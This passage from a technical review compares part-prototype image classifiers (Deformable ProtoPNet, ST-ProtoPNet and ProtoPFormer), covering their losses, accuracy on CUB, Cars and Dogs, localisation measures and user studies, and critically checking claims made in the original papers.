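| DenseNet-121 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
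| DenseNet-161 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 81.2 |

Letting the pieces move adds less than 0.1 points on average to the 2 by 2 version. It adds 5.9 and 4.3 points to the 3 by 3 version with the two VGG backbones, but at most 0.6 with the other five. Results for 3 by 3 prototypes are similar on Stanford Dogs, with a gain of 3.1 points on VGG-19 and no gain on ResNet-152 or DenseNet-161.

The rigid 2 by 2 version already beats ProtoPNet by 4.9 points on average, so movement accounts for little of the improvement. The rest may come from the cosine similarity, the margin, the larger prototypes or the finer grid. The movable 2 by 2 version beats both ProtoPNet and the plain backbone in every case, as Donnelly and colleagues claim for their network in general, but the 3 by 3 version does worse than the plain ResNet-152 and both plain DenseNets. Pretraining also contributed to the best single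 result, 86.4%, because that ResNet-50 was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, while the other backbones were pretrained on ImageNet.

Another ablation on ResNet-50 tested the margin and the orthogonality loss with movable 2 by 2 prototypes. With the margin, accuracy was 86.4% with or without the orthogonality loss. Without the margin, adding the orthogonality loss lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 85.2%.

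Ma and colleagues report that Deformable ProtoPNet with 2 by 2 prototypes on DenseNet-161 reached 80.9% accuracy on CUB and 88.7% on Stanford Cars, and they attribute both figures to the original paper. That paper reports 81.2% on CUB and has no results on Cars, so the source of these figures is unclear. If the Cars figure is right, Deformable ProtoPNet was less accurate on Cars than ProtoPNet, which reached 89.5%.

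### Pose and the quality of the prototypes

Donnelly and colleagues designed the network to handle changes of pose, but their only direct evidence that it does so is a set of pictures showing a prototype's boxes in different arrangements on different birds and dogs. They describe "some semantic correspondence" between most pieces and the patches they match, and acknowledge that some pairs don't correspond. They did not run the stricter test that CUB's keypoints would allow, such as checking whether a piece that marks the beak in one photograph still marks it after the head turns.

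The accuracy results don't fit the pose explanation well either. A rigid 2 by 2 prototype spans the same width as a rigid 3 by 3 one, so a turned head should displace its corner pieces just as much, yet letting those pieces move barely improves accuracy. One possible reason is that each deep convolutional feature draws on a wide area of the image and so already tolerates small shifts.

In an evaluation by other researchers, *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* reports a consistency score of 39.7 and a stability score of 48.5 for Deformable ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist. The consistency score means that about 60% of the prototypes failed to stay on one body part across images. But this score is a poor fit for deformable prototypes because it is based on which keypoints fall inside a fixed-size box around the peak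 of the similarity map. For a deformable prototype, that peak is the centre, and the pieces may lie outside the box.

Human judgements of Deformable ProtoPNet are not encouraging. In the crowd-worker study *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, ProtoPNet and TesNet did best. Deformable ProtoPNet received lower similarity ratings, which the paper attributes to its smaller patches. Ma and colleagues showed ten students, all with some background in machine learning, three networks' explanations for ten bird photographs. Participants commented that ProtoPNet's regions were too broad to identify a specific part, and that Deformable ProtoPNet's were less accurate in pinpointing one.

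### Whether the pieces belong together

Ma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Deformable ProtoPNet, object that its prototypes tend to be incoherent. The pieces of one prototype may show a beak, a wing and a patch of background, because no part of the loss rewards them for showing the same feature. The orthogonality loss discourages it, since two pieces that both show the beak would have similar vectors and the loss would push them apart. Their own network uses a loss that pulls the pieces of a prototype towards each other, and they note that orthogonality between pieces would conflict with it.

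Part of this disagreement is about what a prototype should be. Donnelly and colleagues intended each piece to represent a separate concept, and they count the extra context as a benefit. A prototype made of a crown, a beak and a throat can reasonably describe a head. But the class score uses only the sum over the pieces, which can be high even when one piece matches badly. In the worked example, the rigid prototype still scored 0.725 with its beak piece on the sky. If the pieces have no common meaning, a user has to check four or nine separate comparisons for every prototype, and projection onto a single image does not reduce that work.

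### Fractional offsets on transformer tokens

Ma and colleagues also argue that the method is unsuitable for vision transformers, because fractional offsets rely on a continuous feature space and a transformer outputs discrete tokens. Taken literally, this argument would also rule out convolutional networks, which output a finite grid of vectors and need interpolation to fill in the values between them. The patch tokens of a 224 by 224 image form a 14 by 14 grid, the same size that Deformable ProtoPNet already uses, so the head can interpolate between them too.

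A weaker version of the objection is more convincing. Neighbouring positions in a convolutional grid depend on heavily overlapping windows, so a blend of two neighbours is plausibly close to what the backbone would output for a point between them. A vision transformer starts from squares that don't overlap, and attention can give neighbouring tokens very different content, so a blend of a wing token and a sky token may not resemble the token of any real patch. Ma and colleagues don't report a test of how serious this is, such as shifting a photograph by half a patch and comparing the new tokens with the interpolated ones.

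The norm-preserving formula causes a more definite problem, because its square root is never negative and so discards minus signs. This does no harm to features that have passed through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, but transformer tokens normally contain negative numbers. Even at a whole-number position, the formula would turn the token (−0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine with the original is only 0.28. A simple remedy is to take the ordinary weighted average and rescale it to length $r$. Rounding the offsets to whole tokens would avoid blending, but a small change in an offset would then leave the score unchanged, so gradient descent could no longer adjust the offsets. Ma and colleagues instead match each piece directly to a whole token.

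Xue and colleagues had already run Deformable ProtoPNet on transformer tokens in 2022. They replaced its upsampling layer with a 1 by 1 convolution and an activation function, which would also remove negative values if the function was a ReLU or a sigmoid. Accuracy on CUB, in per cent, was below that of the plain transformers:

| Backbone | No prototypes | TesNet | Deformable ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
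| DeiT-Ti | 80.57 | 77.72 | 75.79 |
| DeiT-S | 84.28 | 81.36 | 79.53 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 83.95 | 81.52 | 81.09 |

Deformable ProtoPNet therefore works on tokens, but not well. Fractional offsets are probably not the main reason, since TesNet has none and also lost 2.4 to 2.9 points. On Stanford Dogs, Deformable ProtoPNet beat TesNet on all three backbones, by 2.7 to 4.5 points. The comparison is also uneven, because Xue and colleagues removed projection and the cluster and separation losses from TesNet to improve its accuracy, but list no such change for Deformable ProtoPNet.

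Deformable ProtoPNet's prototypes had a different fault on these backbones. In Xue and colleagues' pictures, some marked the grass around a dog instead of the dog. Interpolation alone would not explain this, because ProtoPNet's prototypes, which have no offsets, also marked the background. Zhu, Fan and colleagues later tested Deformable ProtoPNet on DINO and DINOv2, but isolating the effect of the offsets would require comparing rigid and movable prototypes on the same tokens.

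## ST-ProtoPNet: prototypes near to and far from the class boundary

Training in ProtoPNet and TesNet tends to push the prototypes of different classes apart. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind TesNet, argue in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* that this produces prototypes that are too easy to learn. Such prototypes, which they call trivial, can miss the subtle features that separate similar species and may represent the background instead. Their network, ST-ProtoPNet, combines trivial prototypes with support prototypes, which training pulls towards the boundary between classes.

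### The analogy with support vectors

The name comes from the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples on either side. Those nearest examples are called support vectors. The SVM classifies a new example using a weighted sum of its similarities to the support vectors, and does not use training examples further from the boundary.

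ProtoPNet classifies by similarity to stored training examples that lie well inside each class. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on two interlocking crescents of points. ProtoPNet's prototypes lay far from the class boundary, while prototypes trained with the new loss lay close to it, much like the support vectors of an SVM.

The analogy is loose, however. Training an SVM finds the widest gap between the classes, and the support vectors are the examples that limit it. ST-ProtoPNet fixes the number of prototypes in advance and uses a loss to pull them towards the boundary. The success of SVMs doesn't show that pulling prototypes towards the boundary will improve a network whose features are still changing.

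### Two branches with opposite losses

ST-ProtoPNet has one convolutional backbone and two branches, one for each kind of prototype. Both branches use cross-entropy, cluster and separation losses based on similarity, and TesNet's orthonormality loss, which keeps the prototypes of a class at right angles. Each branch then adds one loss of its own. With $P_c$ the prototypes of class $c$, all of length 1, the two losses to minimise are:

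$$L_{\mathrm{support}}=-\sum_{c<c'}\;\min_{p\in P_c,\,q\in P_{c'}} p\cdot q$$

$$L_{\mathrm{trivial}}=\sum_{c<c'}\;\max_{p\in P_c,\,q\in P_{c'}} p\cdot q$$

For every two classes, the support branch pulls the least similar pair of prototypes together, and the trivial branch pushes the most similar pair apart.

Both losses have a weight of 1, the cluster loss 0.8 and the orthonormality loss 0.001. The separation loss has a weight of 0.48 in the support branch and 0.08 in the trivial branch. The support branch can use the larger weight, even though Wang and colleagues partly blame the separation loss for trivial prototypes, because that loss also moves the image features. The branch can therefore hold the prototypes together while forcing the features apart.

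Each branch has its own prototypes, class weights and pair of small convolutional layers after the backbone. Training alternates between the branches from batch to batch, and projection works as in ProtoPNet. The final score of a class is the sum of its scores from the two branches. For one photograph of a parakeet auklet, the support branch contributed 22.9 and the trivial branch 20.3, for a total of 43.2.

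Every class has equal numbers of both kinds of prototype, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024), a review, suggests that classes of unequal size may need a flexible split between the two kinds.

### Two sparrows in two dimensions

Suppose every patch has a feature vector of length 1 in a plane, so its angle describes it completely. Head patches lie at 50° for clay-coloured sparrows and at 40° for Brewer's sparrows, with the class boundary at 45°. Clay-coloured sparrows usually appear in front of grass (85°) and Brewer's sparrows in front of sagebrush (5°).

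Trivial prototypes would settle on the grass and the sagebrush, which are easy to tell apart and have a dot product of only 0.17. Support prototypes would settle on the two heads, whose dot product is 0.98. The table shows the scores for a clay-coloured sparrow photographed against a sky that matches no prototype, so only its head contributes to the scores.

| Prototypes | Prototype angles | Head angles | Clay-coloured score | Brewer's score | Gap |
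|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 85°, 5° | 50°, 40° | 0.819 | 0.707 | 0.112 |
| Support | 50°, 40° | 50°, 40° | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| Support, after the features spread | 50°, 40° | 65°, 25° | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.060 |
| Support, after projection | 65°, 25° | 65°, 25° | 1.000 | 0.766 | 0.234 |

The trivial prototypes separate the species better at first, but only by comparing a head with grass and sagebrush. The support prototypes give a more useful explanation because they compare the head with two heads, but the gap is tiny. Training has to spread the heads apart, for example to 65° and 25°, to reduce the cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues expect support prototypes to help partly because they force the features apart in this way. Projection then moves the prototypes onto the heads, which widens the gap further but leaves the prototypes 40° apart instead of 10°.

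### How close the prototypes end up

Something similar seems to happen in the real network. On cropped CUB photographs, Wang and colleagues measured the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between prototypes of different classes and between the image features nearest to those prototypes.

| Backbone | Kind | Distance between prototypes | Distance between nearest features |
|---|---|---|---|
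| VGG-19 | Support | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| VGG-19 | Trivial | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-34 | Support | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-34 | Trivial | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The two losses clearly have the intended effect on the prototypes. But the measurements must have been taken before projection, because projection makes each prototype identical to its nearest training feature. If projection uses the features in the last column, the support prototypes of the VGG-19 network are no closer to other classes than the trivial prototypes are. With ResNet-34, part of the difference remains.

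A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), points to the same weakness in older networks. It found that the learned prototypes of ProtoPNet and TesNet lay far from the nearest real patches, and that accuracy dropped sharply at each projection.

The distances also conflict with the orthonormality loss. Five perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length √5, so the dot product of two such sums is at most 5, which is an average of at most 0.2 over the 25 pairs of vectors. If the prototypes within each class were perpendicular, the average distance between classes could therefore not fall below 0.8. The measured averages are 0.73 and 0.65. If these averages cover all pairs, the support prototypes of a class must partly resemble one another.

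### Accuracy by backbone

The first table shows accuracy in per cent on CUB and Stanford Cars photographs cropped to the object. The combined network has ten prototypes per class. Each accuracy is the average of five runs of a network with a single backbone.

| Backbone | CUB, trivial | CUB, support | CUB, both | Cars, trivial | Cars, support | Cars, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.8 | 81.7 | 82.9 | 90.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
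| VGG-19 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.9 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.6 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

On CUB, support prototypes are more accurate than trivial ones on every backbone, by about 0.7 points on average, and using both adds another 0.9 points. The full ST-ProtoPNet beats TesNet by 1.3 points on average. On Cars, it leads TesNet by only 0.5 points, and the plain ResNets are still more accurate than ST-ProtoPNet (92.6% and 92.8%, against 91.4% and 92.0%).

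The next table covers uncropped photographs, with 40 prototypes per class on CUB and 90 on Stanford Dogs. These numbers match the number of vectors in Deformable ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per class. For CUB, the ResNet-50 is again pretrained on iNaturalist.

| Backbone | CUB, trivial | CUB, support | CUB, both | Dogs, trivial | Dogs, support | Dogs, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.0 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.0 | 79.1 |
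| VGG-19 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 77.5 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 83.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.1 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.6 |

Support prototypes lead by only 0.3 points on average on both datasets. On full CUB photographs, ST-ProtoPNet's average lead over TesNet is 1.5 points with 40 prototypes per class but 0.2 with ten. With 40, a user has four times as many comparisons to check.

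These set-ups are easy to mix up. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) lists an accuracy of 86.1% for ST-ProtoPNet on CUB beside a total of 8,000 prototypes, but that accuracy comes from the version with 2,000 prototypes on the cropped photographs.

Ensembles, which add the class scores of networks with different backbones, have the highest accuracy. An ensemble of five ST-ProtoPNets reached 88.1% on cropped CUB and 88.4% on full CUB, and Wang and colleagues report 94.1% on Cars and 88.7% on Dogs with five-network ensembles.

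### Does nearness to the boundary explain the gain?

Wang and colleagues' ablation gives some reason to doubt that nearness to the class boundary is the main source of the gain, because the opposite loss helps almost as much. With only the cluster, separation and orthonormality losses, their network scored 86.5% on full CUB with ResNet-50 and 80.9% on Dogs with ResNet-34. Adding a loss that pulls the prototypes of different classes together raised these figures to 87.5% and 83.0%. Adding one that pushes them apart instead raised them to 87.2% and 82.6%.

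Combining two branches trained from different initial values might improve accuracy even if both learned the same kind of prototype, so Wang and colleagues also tested pairs of the same kind on cropped CUB. Averaged across the six backbones, two trivial branches reached 83.1% accuracy, two support branches 83.6%, and one of each 84.2%. The mixed pair was the most accurate on every backbone. The benefit of mixing is small but consistent, although it may come from having two different branches rather than from where their prototypes lie.

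Accuracy also depends on the weight of the new losses. With ResNet-34 on cropped CUB, accuracy was 81.6% without them, 83.5% at the published weight of 1, and 81.8% at a weight of 10.

### Which prototypes lie on the bird

Wang and colleagues claim that support prototypes mainly mark the object, while trivial ones mark both the object and the background. They tested localisation with VGG-19 on full CUB photographs, averaging the heat maps of all prototypes of a class and comparing the result with hand-drawn bird outlines.

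| Measure (%) | ProtoPNet | TesNet | Deformable ProtoPNet | Trivial | Support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the heat map on the bird (higher is better) | 48.66 | 59.38 | 52.09 | 63.05 | 63.87 | 66.43 |
| Overlap with the bird's outline (higher is better) | 38.03 | 36.92 | 40.77 | 37.74 | 42.04 | 41.05 |
| Mean activation outside relative to inside (lower is better) | 37.26 | 38.97 | 28.68 | 34.48 | 28.69 | 28.09 |
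| Deletion score (lower is better) | 7.39 | 5.86 | 5.99 | 6.06 | 5.80 | 5.74 |

The deletion score records how quickly the predicted class loses probability as the most activated pixels are removed.

Support prototypes do better than trivial ones on all four measures, but by varying amounts. Their share of the heat map on the bird is less than one point higher, while both kinds beat ProtoPNet by more than 14 points. The combined network has a larger share on the bird than the support network, so adding trivial prototypes did not shift the average heat map towards the background. However, an average could hide a single prototype on the sea among several on the bird.

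A pruning test gives stronger support for the claim. Wang and colleagues applied ProtoPNet's method for pruning background prototypes, which removes any prototype with fewer than three of its six nearest training patches from its own class. On cropped CUB with VGG-19 and without the orthonormality loss, this removed 666 prototypes from ProtoPNet, 701 from the trivial network and 409 from the support network. The support network lost the fewest even though its training pulls prototypes towards other classes, which could have led to more removals. However, this pruning still misses background specific to one species.

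The published pictures are mostly consistent with the claim. On albatrosses, some trivial prototypes marked the sea, while support prototypes marked heads and bellies. But trivial prototypes can also fall on the object. On cars, which fill most of the cropped photograph, they rarely marked the background and instead marked lights, wheels, doors and windows, while support prototypes concentrated on lights and front bumpers.

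None of these measurements tests semantic coherence. Turbé and colleagues tested it on FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset with exact labels for five bird parts. Their own network scored 0.65 for consistency, and ST-ProtoPNet scored lower.

### Transformers and self-supervised backbones

ST-ProtoPNet appears to have no published results on a vision transformer or a self-supervised backbone. Neither Zhu and colleagues' comparison on DINO and DINOv2 nor Ma and colleagues' comparison on DeiT and CaiT includes it.

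The two new losses act only on the prototype vectors, so they don't require a convolutional backbone. But the gain may not carry over to transformers. Wang and colleagues based much of their model's head on TesNet, which was less accurate than the plain transformers when Xue and colleagues tested it on DeiT and CaiT. Better heat maps would also mean less on a transformer, where a token on the bird may carry information from the background. Support prototypes are supposed to work by forcing the features of similar classes apart, but a frozen backbone's features can't change, so only the small layers after it could adapt.

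## ProtoPFormer: prototypes on a transformer that drift to the background

ProtoPNet, TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet and ST-ProtoPNet were designed for convolutional backbones. In 2022 Xue and colleagues attached the first three to vision transformers and found that the prototypes often marked the background, which they call the distraction problem. Their network, ProtoPFormer, tries to correct this with a mask that removes background patches and a loss that gathers each prototype's matches in one place. The revised paper, presented in 2024 at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, adds an explanation of the problem and a user study.

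### Scattered similarity maps

In a photograph of a painted bunting, ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone highlighted the bird's head and wings. With DeiT-Ti, the smallest transformer in the study, it highlighted scattered patches of both the bird and the background. With the larger DeiT-S, two of ProtoPNet's prototypes matched the background in an image of a red-winged blackbird. Xue and colleagues suggest that the prototypes learn cues that accompany the object but aren't part of it, such as the grass around a dog.

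They attribute the scattering to the similarity between tokens. The average similarity over all pairs of positions in an image was much higher for the transformer than for the convolutional network. A prototype that matches one patch token then matches many others almost as well, so its map has no clear peak.

This is probably only part of the explanation. If every token contained the same extra component, all pairwise similarities would rise, but a prototype could include that component too and still single out the same patch. The average over all pairs does not measure what matters, which is whether the remaining differences between tokens follow the object's parts.

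Xue and colleagues also changed more than the backbone in this test. They removed projection and the cluster and separation losses from both ProtoPNet and TesNet. The prototypes in these pictures are therefore free vectors shaped only by the classification loss, and we can't tell from the pictures which effects come from the transformer and which from the simpler training.

### Older prototype heads on DeiT and CaiT

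The table gives accuracy in per cent on uncropped photographs, averaged over six runs.

| Dataset and backbone | No prototypes | ProtoPNet | TesNet | Deformable ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | ViT-NeT | ProtoPFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, DeiT-Ti | 80.57 | 81.36 | 77.72 | 75.79 | 68.50 | 81.98 | 82.26 |
| CUB, DeiT-S | 84.28 | 84.04 | 81.36 | 79.53 | 70.57 | 84.26 | 84.85 |
| CUB, CaiT-XXS-24 | 83.95 | 84.02 | 81.52 | 81.09 | 72.33 | 84.51 | 84.79 |
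| Cars, DeiT-Ti | 86.21 | 86.84 | 84.69 | 82.01 | 70.02 | 88.41 | 88.48 |
| Cars, DeiT-S | 90.06 | 88.21 | 87.31 | 87.42 | 74.95 | 91.34 | 90.86 |
| Cars, CaiT-XXS-24 | 90.19 | 88.87 | 88.12 | 87.51 | 73.15 | 91.54 | 91.04 |
| Dogs, DeiT-Ti | 81.05 | 81.47 | 76.54 | 79.26 | 68.46 | 80.96 | 82.20 |
| Dogs, DeiT-S | 89.00 | 86.85 | 75.08 | 79.59 | 72.73 | 88.21 | 89.97 |
| Dogs, CaiT-XXS-24 | 85.62 | 84.62 | 77.01 | 80.67 | 73.69 | 84.67 | 86.26 |

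TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet score below the plain transformer in all nine rows, and TesNet loses almost 14 points on Stanford Dogs with DeiT-S. Xue and colleagues say that ProtoPNet also loses accuracy on transformers, but it beats the plain transformer in four rows, including all three with DeiT-Ti, and its largest loss is 2.2 points.

ProtoPFormer also states that ProtoPNet performs notably worse on transformers than on convolutional backbones, but the published CUB figures suggest the opposite. On uncropped photographs, Donnelly and colleagues report 70.3% to 75.4% accuracy for ProtoPNet with convolutional backbones pretrained on ImageNet, while ProtoPFormer reports 81.4% to 84.0% for it with transformers. The two papers trained their networks differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, switching to transformers seems to have raised ProtoPNet's accuracy by several points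 while its similarity maps became worse.

ViT-NeT, which Kim, Nam and Ko published in the same year as ProtoPFormer, also puts prototypes on a transformer. It passes the transformer's features unchanged to a trainable decision tree based on ProtoTree. It is far more accurate than ProtoTree, which trails the plain transformers by 12 to 17 points. On Cars, it has the highest accuracy in the table with DeiT-S and CaiT. But the tree is large, and with DeiT-Ti on CUB, ViT-NeT has 10.4 million parameters, compared with 5.6 million for the plain transformer and 6.3 million for ProtoPFormer. In Xue and colleagues' pictures, its prototypes also marked the grass around dogs.

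### Finding the foreground with attention rollout

ProtoPFormer has two sets of prototypes. It compares the local prototypes, ten per class, with the patch tokens, as in ProtoPNet. It compares the global prototypes, ten per class on CUB and five on the other two datasets, with the class token. Each set produces class scores, and the network adds the two sets of scores with fixed weights. The class weights inside each branch also stay fixed during training.

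The class token also helps to choose which patches the local prototypes may use. A patch that influenced the class token strongly is more likely to show the object. The attention weights of a single layer don't measure this influence well, because by then each token already contains information from others. Attention rollout, an existing method that Xue and colleagues adopt, follows the influence through all the layers:

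$$A^{(l)}=I+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_h^{(l)},\qquad \tilde A^{(l)}=A^{(l)}\tilde A^{(l-1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(0)}=I$$

Here $A_h^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $H$ is the number of heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each token that a layer passes on unchanged. The class token's row of $\tilde A$ gives how much each patch influences the class token.

Suppose there are two layers and two patches, one showing a bird's head and the other a branch. The rows below give the relevant averaged attention weights.

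| Layer and token | To class token | To head | To branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Layer 1, head | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, branch | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In layer 2 the class token attends more to the branch than to the head. But the branch token took most of its layer 1 update from the head, and the rollout includes this indirect influence. The head's influence is 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.59, and the branch's is 1.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.97, so a mask that keeps one patch keeps the head.

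ProtoPFormer computes its mask from the rollout up to the second-to-last layer. The mask keeps the 81 most influential of the 196 patches, except on Cars, where it keeps 121. In the last layer, tokens can attend only to the kept patches, and the local prototypes can match only those.

The mask keeps the same number of patches for every photograph in a dataset. If a distant bird covers 30 patches, at least 51 of the 81 kept patches show background. If the bird fills the frame, the mask has to discard part of it. The mask also relies on a class token trained only on class labels, so it may keep the water behind a duck if water helps to identify the species.

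A more basic limitation is that the mask is applied so late. In a twelve-layer transformer, foreground and background patches exchange information freely in the first eleven layers. In the example, the branch token contains a good deal of information about the head by the time the mask removes it. A token on the bird can also carry information about the branch to the prototypes. The mask therefore controls which positions a heat map can mark, but does little to ensure that a prototype's score depends only on the pixels there.

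### The centre and spread of a similarity map

The mask may still leave a prototype with matches all over the bird. Xue and colleagues therefore fit a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill, to each local prototype's similarity map. The fit requires only a weighted mean and a weighted covariance:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_i s_i x_i}{\sum_i\gamma_i s_i},\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_i s_i(x_i-\hat\mu)(x_i-\hat\mu)^\top}{\sum_i\gamma_i s_i-1}$$

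Here $x_i$ is the position of patch $i$, $s_i$ is its similarity to the prototype, and $\gamma_i$ is 1 if the mask keeps the patch and 0 otherwise. The map's centre of gravity is $\hat\mu$, and the diagonal of $\hat\Sigma$ gives its vertical and horizontal spread.

Suppose a prototype matches four of the patches that the mask kept and has zero similarity to the rest.

| Patch | Row | Column | Similarity |
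|---|---|---|---|
| Crown | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Beak | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Throat | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Branch | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The similarities add up to 10. The centre's row is (4 × 3 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 8) / 10 = 4.2, and its column is also 4.2, so the centre falls on a patch that the prototype doesn't match at all. For the vertical spread, the weighted squared distances are 4 × 1.44 for the crown, 2 × 1.44 for the beak, 2 × 0.04 for the throat and 2 × 14.44 for the branch. They sum to 37.6, and dividing by 10 − 1 gives 4.18. The horizontal spread is the same. Without the match on the branch, the centre would move to row 3.25 and column 3.25, and both spreads would fall to 0.21.

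The concentration loss has one term for the centres and one for the spread:

$$L_\mu=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i\ne j}\max\big(t_\mu-\lVert\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j\rVert_2,\,0\big),\qquad L_\sigma=\mathrm{tr}\big(\max(0,\hat\Sigma-t_\sigma)\big)$$

The first sum runs over pairs of the $m=10$ local prototypes of a class. The thresholds are $t_\mu=2$ and $t_\sigma=1$. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus the two terms, weighted by 0.5 and 0.1 respectively.

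The map in the example has a spread loss of 2 × (4.18 − 1) = 6.36 with the branch, which adds 0.64 to the total loss, and a spread loss of zero without it. The prototype contributes 4 to the class score in both cases because the head uses only the maximum, so the classification loss alone would not penalize the stray match.

The centre term discourages duplicate prototypes. If all ten prototypes of a class had the same centre, the term would add 0.5 × 90 × 2 / 100 = 0.9 to the total. Unlike TesNet's orthonormality loss, this term acts on positions in the photograph, which is closer to what a user sees. But two centres only have to be a couple of patches apart, so two prototypes could both lie on a large bird's breast.

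The loss is computed on one image at a time and doesn't depend on whether a match falls on the bird or its surroundings. A compact match on the branch would have the same spread of 0.21 as one on the head and would add nothing to the loss, so the mask alone has to keep prototypes off the background. A prototype could also mark the head in one photograph and the tail in the next without any penalty, so any semantic coherence has to come from the features and the classification loss.

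### Accuracy, and how much each branch contributes

ProtoPFormer beats the plain transformer in all nine rows of the accuracy table, by 1.1 points on average. On CUB it reaches 82.26% with DeiT-Ti, 84.85% with DeiT-S and 84.79% with CaiT, which is 0.8 to 0.9 points above the rerun ProtoPNet. On Cars it leads ProtoPNet by 1.6 to 2.7 points. It has the highest accuracy in seven rows and comes second to ViT-NeT in the other two.

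These gains could come from the mask, the concentration loss or the global branch. The global branch has little to do with object parts, because comparing the class token with stored vectors is much like ordinary classification. Xue and colleagues tested the branches separately in 2022, but their chart of the results has no printed values, so readers can't get precise figures for what each branch adds.

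Xue and colleagues argue that the global and local branches correct each other's mistakes, using a photograph of an indigo bunting as an example. They write that the global prototypes give a slightly higher score to another species, the boat-tailed grackle, and that the local prototypes correct this by matching the bunting's head, belly and feet. The scores in the accompanying figure don't fit this account. The bunting's total is 32.24 (14.22 + 18.02) and the grackle's is 24.36 (13.25 + 11.11). Both of the bunting's scores are higher than both of the grackle's, so neither branch can have scored the grackle higher.

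### Evidence that the prototypes moved onto the object

Most of the evidence that the distraction problem exists, and that ProtoPFormer fixes it, comes from pictures. The main comparison shows the two most activated local prototypes for each of six methods on images of two birds and two dogs, which Xue and colleagues say they picked at random. ProtoPFormer's heat maps are compact and lie on heads, bellies and the undersides of birds, while those of the other methods are scattered.

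Neither the 2022 version with its supplement nor the 2024 paper reports how much of a prototype's similarity falls on the object. CUB's bounding boxes would be enough to measure this, and Wang and colleagues later measured it for ST-ProtoPNet with hand-drawn outlines. The only related measurement in the 2024 paper is the average similarity between tokens, which is lower in ProtoPFormer than in ProtoPNet on the same kind of backbone but doesn't involve the object's position.

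The pictures also favour ProtoPFormer because its mask removes 115 patches from a bird photograph. Its local prototypes can't mark those patches, whatever they have learned. The same mask would clear those patches from ProtoPNet's maps too. A fair test of the prototypes themselves would compare both networks with the mask or both without it, but the published pictures don't include that comparison.

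The 2024 version adds a study in which 186 participants judged explanations of bird classifications made by networks with a DeiT-Ti backbone. The study follows HIVE, a protocol for testing visual explanations on people. In the agreement task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and stated how much they trusted it. In the distinction task, they used the methods' activation maps to choose the correct explanation. The table gives the results in per cent.

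| Task | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | TesNet | ViT-NeT | ProtoPFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, correct predictions | 33.54 | 51.67 | 50.83 | 23.13 | 66.88 |
| Agreement, incorrect predictions | 63.78 | 47.07 | 46.37 | 75.49 | 34.98 |
| Distinction | 8.89 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 10.00 | 56.67 |

ProtoPFormer clearly leads in the distinction task, although the five shares add up to only 79.9% and the paper doesn't explain the rest. People apparently prefer its maps, which is some evidence that the maps look more like object parts.

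The agreement results are harder to interpret because Xue and colleagues don't define the two rows. If each row gives the share of judgements that were right, ProtoPFormer's users accepted 67% of the correct predictions but also 65% of the incorrect ones. On that reading, users of all five methods accepted correct and incorrect predictions at similar rates. ViT-NeT's users, for example, accepted 23% of the correct predictions and 25% of the incorrect ones. The explanations would then differ in how convincing they were, but none would help users notice errors. If the second row instead gives the share of incorrect predictions that users accepted, ProtoPFormer did well, but ProtoPNet's users accepted incorrect predictions almost twice as often as correct ones, which seems less likely.

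### Prototypes without a place or a picture

Ma and colleagues raise two objections to the claim that ProtoPFormer is interpretable. The first is that a global prototype doesn't correspond to any region, so it can't be displayed meaningfully. The global branch therefore can't show a user which part of the indigo bunting looked like the prototype, even though it supplied roughly half of the bunting's score.

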